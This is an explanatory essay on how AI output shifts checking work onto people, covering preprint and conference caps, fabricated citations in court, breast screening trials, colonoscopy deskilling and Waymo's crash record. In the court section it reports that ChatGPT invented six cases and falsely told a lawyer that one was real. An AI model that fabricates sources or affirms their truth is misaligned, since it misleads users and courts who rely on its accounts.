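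arXiv first tried punishment. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for researchers who submit AI slop, as Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media. An expert whom Inside Higher Ed quoted in *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) welcomed the aim but doubted that arXiv's staff could apply the policy on such a scale. A ban also saves little checking at first, because somebody has to find the nonsense before arXiv can ban its author.

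On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a coauthor submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon. Five people who always write together can therefore still submit ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

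About 42,000 papers arrived in October, some 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Both months had 22 weekdays, so extra weekdays don't explain the rise. One month is too short to judge the cap on submissions per author, and there might have been even more papers without it. But such a cap can do little about growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

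Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record. Somebody with AI agents and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, and the cap on submissions treats that person's careful work the same as somebody else's junk. The complaint is fair, but the best argument for the cap is that an author with five papers usually knows which two are best, while a moderator would have to read all five. Raising the limit for authors whose earlier papers caused no trouble would answer part of the objection, although it would also favour people who already have a track record.

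Checking submissions takes more work at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, because its reviewers are supposed to judge whether papers are correct and important. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC limited each author to five submissions, published the submissions with their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work.

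The two previous conferences had each received about 800 papers. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. If three people each spent six hours on every paper, reviewing would take about 30,000 hours, up from about 14,400 for each earlier conference. A limit of five papers per author could not prevent that increase, because few authors would have written more than five for one conference.

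The other two rules may do more good. A rejected paper normally leaves no public trace, so a weak submission does its author little harm. A public list of names lets colleagues see who submitted a paper that turned out to be wrong. The video is quick to make for somebody who understands the proof but takes much longer for anyone else, at least until people start reading out AI-written scripts. STOC has also tried to get authors to check more of their own work. For the 2026 conference it offered them a one-time automated review, and promised in *LLM feedback* not to use the review for anything else.

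### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a decision exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers cited six fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer yes. In June 2023, the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

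The case became famous, but others kept making the same mistake. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving material that AI made up had passed 500 entries by November 2025. In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated.

A federal court in Pennsylvania issued standing orders in 2023 that require lawyers to certify their use of AI. The American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to understand what AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented citations are a foreseeable result of how language models work, so lawyers can no longer excuse them by saying they didn't know the risk.

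*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) optimistically claims that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because they lose more by not checking than by checking. Some still don't check, since new cases keep appearing on Charlotin's list. But the list can't show what share of lawyers is careless, because nobody counts the briefs that lawyers did check.

By a rough calculation, fines alone may not be enough to make lawyers check citations. Looking up 20 citations at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, or $200 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If one AI-written brief in 20 contains an invented case and the other side notices half the time, a $5,000 fine amounts to an average loss of $125 per unchecked brief, less than the cost of checking. If the lawyer also stands to lose clients and reputation, for a total loss of $50,000, the average rises to $1,250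 and checking is clearly worthwhile.

That conclusion depends on the lawyer knowing the risk. If one brief in 20 is bad, there is a 36% chance that a lawyer's first 20 briefs will all be clean, and after 20 clean briefs the lookup starts to feel like a waste of time. Shared responsibility makes the problem worse, as in *Mata*, where the lawyer who signed the filing relied on the colleague who had done the research.

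The opposing side also has to spend time checking citations. Finding a real case takes a minute, but if they can't find a case, they have to rule out a misspelled name, a wrong year and an unpublished decision before accusing their opponent of making it up.

People without a lawyer are in an even weaker position. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines 153 Reddit accounts of people who used AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Far more accounts mention no check. Some of these people may have checked without writing about it, but the paper concludes that many acted on the advice because it was reassuring and sounded like a lawyer's.

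### Whether checking cancels the saving

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the more work AI saves lawyers, the more they have to check by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. Lawyers must be honest with the court and not mislead it, so they can't submit an AI draft without checking it.

Whether this is right depends on what the check includes. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a brief by hand: two finding 15 relevant cases, five reading them, and three writing. With AI, finding the cases takes no time and writing takes half an hour.

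| | By hand | AI, existence check only | AI, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cases | 2 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Checking that they exist | 0 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Reading them | 5 hours | 0 | 5 hours |
| Writing | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| **Total** | **10 hours** | **1 hour** | **6 hours** |

A lawyer who only checks that the cases exist saves nine hours but will miss a real case that doesn't support the argument, while one who reads everything still saves four. The paradox is too pessimistic in this example, because a careful lawyer would have read the cases anyway, so using AI doesn't add that work. It would hold if the draft needed four more hours of corrections, or if nearly all the work were reading. The paradox also explains why the 90% saving in the middle column isn't available to a lawyer who takes the duty to the court seriously.

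The 23% time saving that Zeinali and colleagues measured across many occupations is also modest, and it may be smaller in legal work. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research output. They worried about invented material, incomplete answers and missed legal nuances. Incomplete answers and missed nuances take much longer to detect than a case that doesn't exist.

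Software can check whether cited cases exist with almost no human effort. A program that looks up every citation in a legal database would work rather like a proof checker for this one question, and courts could run it when a brief arrives. Lawyers could also use AI to search for existing decisions instead of asking it to write from memory. Cunningham suggests that future documents could come with proof of some of their properties, such as the accuracy of a legal memo's citations. Someone would still need to spend the five hours reading the cases to check that they support the argument.

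### When everybody has polish

In Cunningham's model, readers see only the sum of quality and polish. Suppose strong papers have a quality of 6 and weak ones 4. Without AI, strong papers have a polish of 8 and weak ones 2, so readers see totals of 14 and 6. AI then gives every paper a polish of 8, and the totals become 14 and 12.

Readers who know that everyone has a polish of 8 can subtract it and recover the exact quality, so in this model AI causes a problem only when readers' impressions are imprecise. Suppose every impression can be off by up to 3 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Without AI, strong papers appear to score between 11 and 17 and weak ones between 3 and 9, so nobody confuses them. With AI, weak papers appear to score between 9 and 15. A score between 11 and 15 could then belong to either kind, and two-thirds of all papers fall in that range.

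Readers will then look at the author's name. Suppose 80% of established authors' papers are strong, but only 40% of newcomers' papers are. For a paper that scores between 11 and 15, these percentages are the reader's best estimate of the chance that it is strong. Somebody who reads only papers more likely to be strong than weak will read the established authors' papers in that range and skip the newcomers'. Two-thirds of the newcomers' strong papers then go unread, whereas without AI all of them would have been read.

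If AI referees reduced the error from 3 points to less than 1, readers could tell a 14 from a 12 again and wouldn't need to look at the name.

### Making the sender pay

Another remedy is to shift some of the cost back to the sender, most directly through a refundable deposit. curl's bounty paid an average of $1,220 per vulnerability, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth $61 on average. If the sender lost the deposit whenever a report failed, a deposit above about $64 would make such reports unprofitable and discourage them. For an expert with a 50% chance of success, a $64 deposit would only lower the expected payoff from $610 to $578.

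Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for a project that wants to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. Now that the bounty has ended, a volunteer who believes a report has a 15% chance of being right would lose $85 on average from a $100 deposit, with no award to offset the loss. Refunding honest mistakes would fix that, but somebody would have to decide which mistakes were honest. Deposits therefore suit programmes that pay rewards, though even there they exclude a student who can't spare $100.

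Reputation scores are easy to collect, but also easy to escape. HackerOne lowers the score of users who send in invalid reports, but they can open a new account the following week. A contributor to curl's mailing list therefore suggested accepting reports only from people with a positive score. Stenberg was willing to try a minimum score, but HackerOne had no such setting. A minimum would have been drastic, because most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before. Verified identities would stop people from starting over while still letting those without a track record send reports, but many security researchers prefer pseudonyms.

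Caps burden newcomers less, because newcomers rarely have three papers to submit in a month. They work best when a few people send most of the submissions. They would have done little for curl, where Stenberg felt that for every bad reporter who left there were a thousand more. Sanctions only work on senders with something to lose, such as a lawyer with a licence and a reputation, or an arXiv author who may need the site for a career. A fine won't deter someone using an anonymous account. Severe penalties can also frighten off careful people, especially beginners, who are less sure that their work is free of mistakes.

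Asking senders for evidence seems to treat newcomers best. Stenberg wants every report to include a reproducer and, if possible, a patch, which a student can supply as well as an expert can. AI has made reproducers so easy to write that they no longer deter many senders. Unlike polish, though, they are still useful, because maintainers can run them and see whether the flaw appears. A good reproducer also reduces the work of checking, while a deposit only shifts it to somebody else.

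Stenberg also asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph, in their own words, that explains the problem and the harm it could do. He advises anyone who can't write one to study the flaw further before sending the report.

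## Breast screening with AI and the upkeep of medical AI

Breast screening programmes have more control over how much checking they do than curl's maintainers have, because they decide how many women to invite and how many people read each scan. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (breast X-ray). They find cancer in only a few of every 1,000 scans, so the second radiologist nearly always confirms that nothing is wrong. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reading.

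### One reader or two

In standard double reading, two radiologists check each mammogram for signs of cancer. They can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. A missed cancer is an escaped error, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm.

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half to double reading and half to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier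 scans, but the radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the scan themselves.

The last row of the table comes from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
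| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with double reading, with almost no change in false alarms. They did about 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with about 419 under double reading.

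The saving came from skipping the second reading for most scans, since only 7.2% scored 10. A software company that reserves human review for risky changes follows the same principle, but MASAI kept at least one human reader for every scan. Readers also had to clear most of the scans the software flagged. If the programme had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women, more than 3,300 of them on false alarms.

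Hernström and colleagues note that whether this saves money depends on the price of the software. Suppose a reading takes one minute and a radiologist costs $150 an hour, so each reading costs $2.50. The AI group needed about 0.92 fewer readings per woman, saving about $2.30. If the software cost more than that per scan, the cancers it helped to find would have to justify the extra cost.

### Ground truth from the cancer registry

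A programme can find more cancers simply by recalling more women, or by finding growths that would never have done harm. The trial therefore needed a ground truth that depended on neither the software nor the radiologists. Pathologists examined tissue from the women with suspected cancer, and the regional cancer registry recorded cancers that screening had missed. *Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, are the main evidence of missed cancers.

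Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result rules out an increase of more than 20%, but the reduction could be due to chance.

They also report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. This measure, called *sensitivity*, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It slightly overstates the AI's advantage. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have grown and been harder to treat later, and others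 might never have caused harm, but finding either kind raises sensitivity.

The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. The AI group had 58 more small invasive tumours than the other group, and no more of the low-grade growths that are most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

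Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reading workload in Denmark fell by 33.5% with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomized the women, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

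### Replacing the second reader

AI can also do the second reading of every scan. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old scans from 50,000 women at two London centres. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, so the potential saving matters there.

Human readings fell by 46%. They would have fallen by half if the software could have handled women with implants and other unusual cases. But when the AI and the human reader disagreed, two people had to settle the case, a step called arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. A rough calculation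 from their published counts gives a saving nearer a third.

Overall accuracy after arbitration was about the same as with two human readers. Arbitrators removed roughly 3,900 false alarms from the AI route, but they also reversed about 117 correct recalls. In 93 of those cases the AI had correctly recommended recall, and 80 of the 93 cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round, up to three years later.

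They often had good reason, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known. Someone who sees healthy tissue at the marked spot will understandably dismiss the warning. Warren and colleagues think that better explanations from the software could save some of these early detections.

### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists can also trust the software too readily. This automation bias is especially risky in a scheme like MASAI's, because most scans have only one reader, who knows the software's score.

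Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
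|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment with brain scans, found a larger difference between experience levels. Inexperienced readers judged 63% of scans clear without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to misleading AI results.

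These experiments exaggerate the harm in ordinary use because they include so many wrong suggestions. The inexperienced readers in the table would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and 78.5% if 2% were wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), correct feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those figures, the AI improves accuracy overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%.

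MASAI's results include whatever automation bias its 16 radiologists had, and the overall outcome was still good. But detection of one type of cancer can be worse even when the average is good. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers read the same scans with and without AI. Of the cancers the software had missed, they found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with its help. In MASAI, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, in the AI group and 40 in the other group. The difference may be due to chance, but screening programmes should keep monitoring results like this.

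It is less clear how to protect readers from faulty AI suggestions. Sánchez reports on a trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given faulty suggestions by a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), a pilot study with mammograms, attempts to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors.

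MASAI's rule that radiologists read the scan before seeing the marks is a sensible precaution, although the trial didn't test it separately. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and Hernström and colleagues intended it to make them slower to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was high. The radiologists still kept their independence. Their instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

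Marked spots on a mammogram are also easy to check, because a radiologist can look at them. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Sánchez suggests that the doctors gained so little because checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

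### Skill without the AI

A human check is worth less if the person doing it gets worse at it. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry about beginners who never learn, but experienced doctors could also lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. In colonoscopies done without it, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

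Other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many of the examinations in the study. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that some differences probably remained. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

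Two of the study's other results make the fall harder to interpret. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. And on days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it. It seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

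A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
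|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. For both groups, the confidence intervals rule out a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland, although three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Relying on AI may make people less attentive for a while without making them permanently worse.

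AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people. A hospital can check how AI affects its own staff by keeping some days without it and comparing their results with those from days when they use it.

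### Testing before use and after updates

Software that did well in a Swedish trial may not work in another hospital, with other machines and patients. Sánchez gives the example of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It also found that 88% of the alerts were false alarms, so staff had to look into about eight alerts to find one real case. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see how often the model was wrong.

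Local tests of screening software need many scans because cancer is rare. At the rates in MASAI's double-reading group, 15,000 women would have about 100 cancers, including those that appear later. If the software catches 80 of the 100, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Ten programmes of this size could pool their data on 1,000 cancers and narrow the range to between 77.5% and 82.5%. Even Warren and colleagues' analysis of more than 45,000 women included too few cancers to measure sensitivity accurately for most subgroups.

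Monitoring for drift has the same difficulty, and interval cancers also take two years to emerge. In the meantime, a programme can watch the scores. If it screens 15,000 women a year and 7.2% of them usually score 10, it should see about 90 such scores a month. A jump to 125 would be a clear sign of a change, such as a new X-ray machine or a software update. Staff would then know to check whether the software had become less accurate, which the jump alone wouldn't show.

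Updates are easier to test, because hospitals can run new software on old scans whose outcomes they already know. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) did this with data from Norway. The newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. It did no better on interval cancers, giving 44.5% of them the top score, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7. An archive like this takes years to build, but each later test needs little beyond computing time and analysis. These tests can't show how radiologists will react to the new scores.

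### What upkeep costs and who pays

The supplier's invoice is only part of what a hospital spends on AI. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) argues that hospitals should also count engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight, and should reassess these costs regularly. Few hospitals seem to calculate them. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026) describes monitoring as recurring staff work. At UW Health, a US hospital group, it involves dashboards, a weekly review and checks on whether staff use the licences. If a hospital records this work under general IT costs, it may not notice that the work takes staff away from other tasks.

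As a rough example, if five people who cost $100 an hour met for an hour every week to review the AI's performance, the meetings would cost $26,000 a year, or $1.73 per scan for a programme with 15,000 scans a year. That would use up three-quarters of the $2.30 per scan saved on readings, before the programme had paid for the software. With 150,000 scans a year, the same meetings would cost 17 cents per scan.

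Clinics do a related kind of checking when they review alerts from heart monitors implanted under the skin. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* estimates that a clinic with 600 patients spends 956 staff hours a year on alerts that need no action, at a cost of $50,399. With monitors that use AI to filter alerts, it would spend 397 hours and $20,929. The clinic would save about $49 per patient a year, but any extra charge for the AI or for overseeing it would reduce that saving.

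Hospitals bear most of these costs at first and pass some of them on to patients and insurers. Sharing the work would reduce the costs. A registry that combines results from many hospitals could detect a loss of accuracy much sooner than any one hospital could, and a laboratory could test each new version once for all of its members. But a shared test of the software alone doesn't measure how people use it. Warren and colleagues did their study because a British pilot of independent testing had concluded that the effect of AI on radiologists' decisions in arbitration also needed to be studied.

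Regulators can lower the manufacturer's costs too. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future updates along with the original product, and then make those updates without a new application. But updates may then become more frequent, and a careful hospital will want to test each one.

Sometimes the right decision is to stop using an AI system. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried one for colonoscopy for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it. The difference was not significant. The unit didn't keep the system, and its doctors went on working as before. A breast screening programme that had let its second readers go would find it much harder to withdraw the AI, because returning to double reading would require about 80% more readings.

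## Driverless cars, test mileage and remote staff

A breast screening programme with 15,000 women has about 100 cancers to learn from, but companies testing driverless cars have far fewer fatal crashes to study. Americans drive roughly 92 million miles for every road death, so a small test fleet could go years without a fatal crash and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### How many miles without a death

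Suppose a car has a chance r of a failure in any one mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the clean record has to be so long that a car with a rate of r would achieve it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

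This is the *zero-failure rule*. To show that a lift door jams less than once in 1,000 uses, for example, a tester has to open it about 3,000 times without a jam.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked whether test driving could show that driverless cars are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, because human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a test fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe. A hundred cars averaging 20 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 16 years to drive that far. With a safety driver in each car at $30 an hour, wages alone would be about $410 million.

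Ruling out more frequent failures costs much less. RAND put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. The rule therefore requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the same cars could drive in 12 weeks for about $6 million in wages.

A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A car with half the human death rate could also fail the test by bad luck, since it would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

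Small improvements take even longer to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 55 deaths over that distance and the safer cars about 44, a gap barely large enough to rule out chance. The paper criticizes RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters little with 44 expected deaths, but it could matter a lot for a car so safe that only two or three were expected.

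### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, no longer has to pay for test drives to gather all its safety evidence, because passengers pay for most of the miles. But passengers and other road users bear some of the risk while the evidence accumulates. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

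| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These results imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Chance could still have a large effect on a count as small as three, but the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

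Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since people crash more often in dense parts of a city. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers also raise the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

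The crash rates used to compare Waymo cars with human drivers count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done equally badly. Counting crashes would make the human drivers in this example look twice as safe as the Waymo car.

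The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human benchmarks were 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Against the Los Angeles benchmark, San Francisco's reduction would have been 73%. The benchmarks may differ because traffic does, but police may also record crashes less completely in some places.

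The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The age of the cars seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

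An outside study found a smaller advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study covers an earlier period and includes minor crashes, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's figures on injuries. Waymo also publishes the mileage and crash lists behind its results, so other researchers can easily recalculate them.

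Some harm never appears in crash figures. The news article *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a driverless car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government.

### What is still unknown about deaths

Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. The company says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the result. The national rate also isn't the right benchmark for city streets.

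The fall in serious crashes is good evidence that deaths have fallen too, if about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. But software could fail in ways that people rarely do, and such a failure at high speed might be much deadlier than an ordinary collision. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations about the data, partly because the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

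### When the software changes

Waymo's record covers miles driven by many versions of its software. Strictly speaking, a new version has no record of its own at release. The next table applies the zero-failure rule to a new version installed on the whole fleet, assuming the fleet drives the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026.

| Outcome | Miles needed without a failure | Time needed |
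|---|---|---|
| Injury crash, Waymo's benchmark | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death, Waymo's benchmark | 14 million | About 3½ weeks |
| Death, RAND's national rate | 275 million | About 16 months |

If Waymo released a new version of its driving software every month, it could learn a lot about each version's injury crashes but almost nothing about deaths in its crashes before replacing it. Recordings of old drives are also less useful for testing an update than old mammograms are, because a recording can't fully show what would have happened if the car had steered differently.

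Waymo says it tests every version against fixed criteria before release and uses the road record to check whether this approval process works. It sets out its reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. The reduction in serious crashes was 90% after 127 million miles and 95% after 271 million. This supports Waymo's approach, because it suggests that new versions haven't made the cars less safe on roads where they already drove.

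### Freeways and school buses

Waymo's record on city streets gave little evidence of how its cars would handle freeways, which were a new kind of road for them. In April 2026 Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the software had failed to recognize the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

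The update didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways the next day, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but at the end of the month its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

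A second recall concerned hand signals. A car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection and crashed after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the problem would not have shown up in crash figures alone. Near misses are more common than crashes, so using them to test a repair takes less driving, but somebody has to notice and record them.

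The incidents also show a weakness in the zero-failure rule, which treats every mile as independent. Five of the six errors in Phoenix happened on the same day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with identical software can make the same mistake at the same cones. Seven clean trips past one construction site therefore provide little more evidence than one trip, and a large mileage may provide much less evidence than the rule implies.

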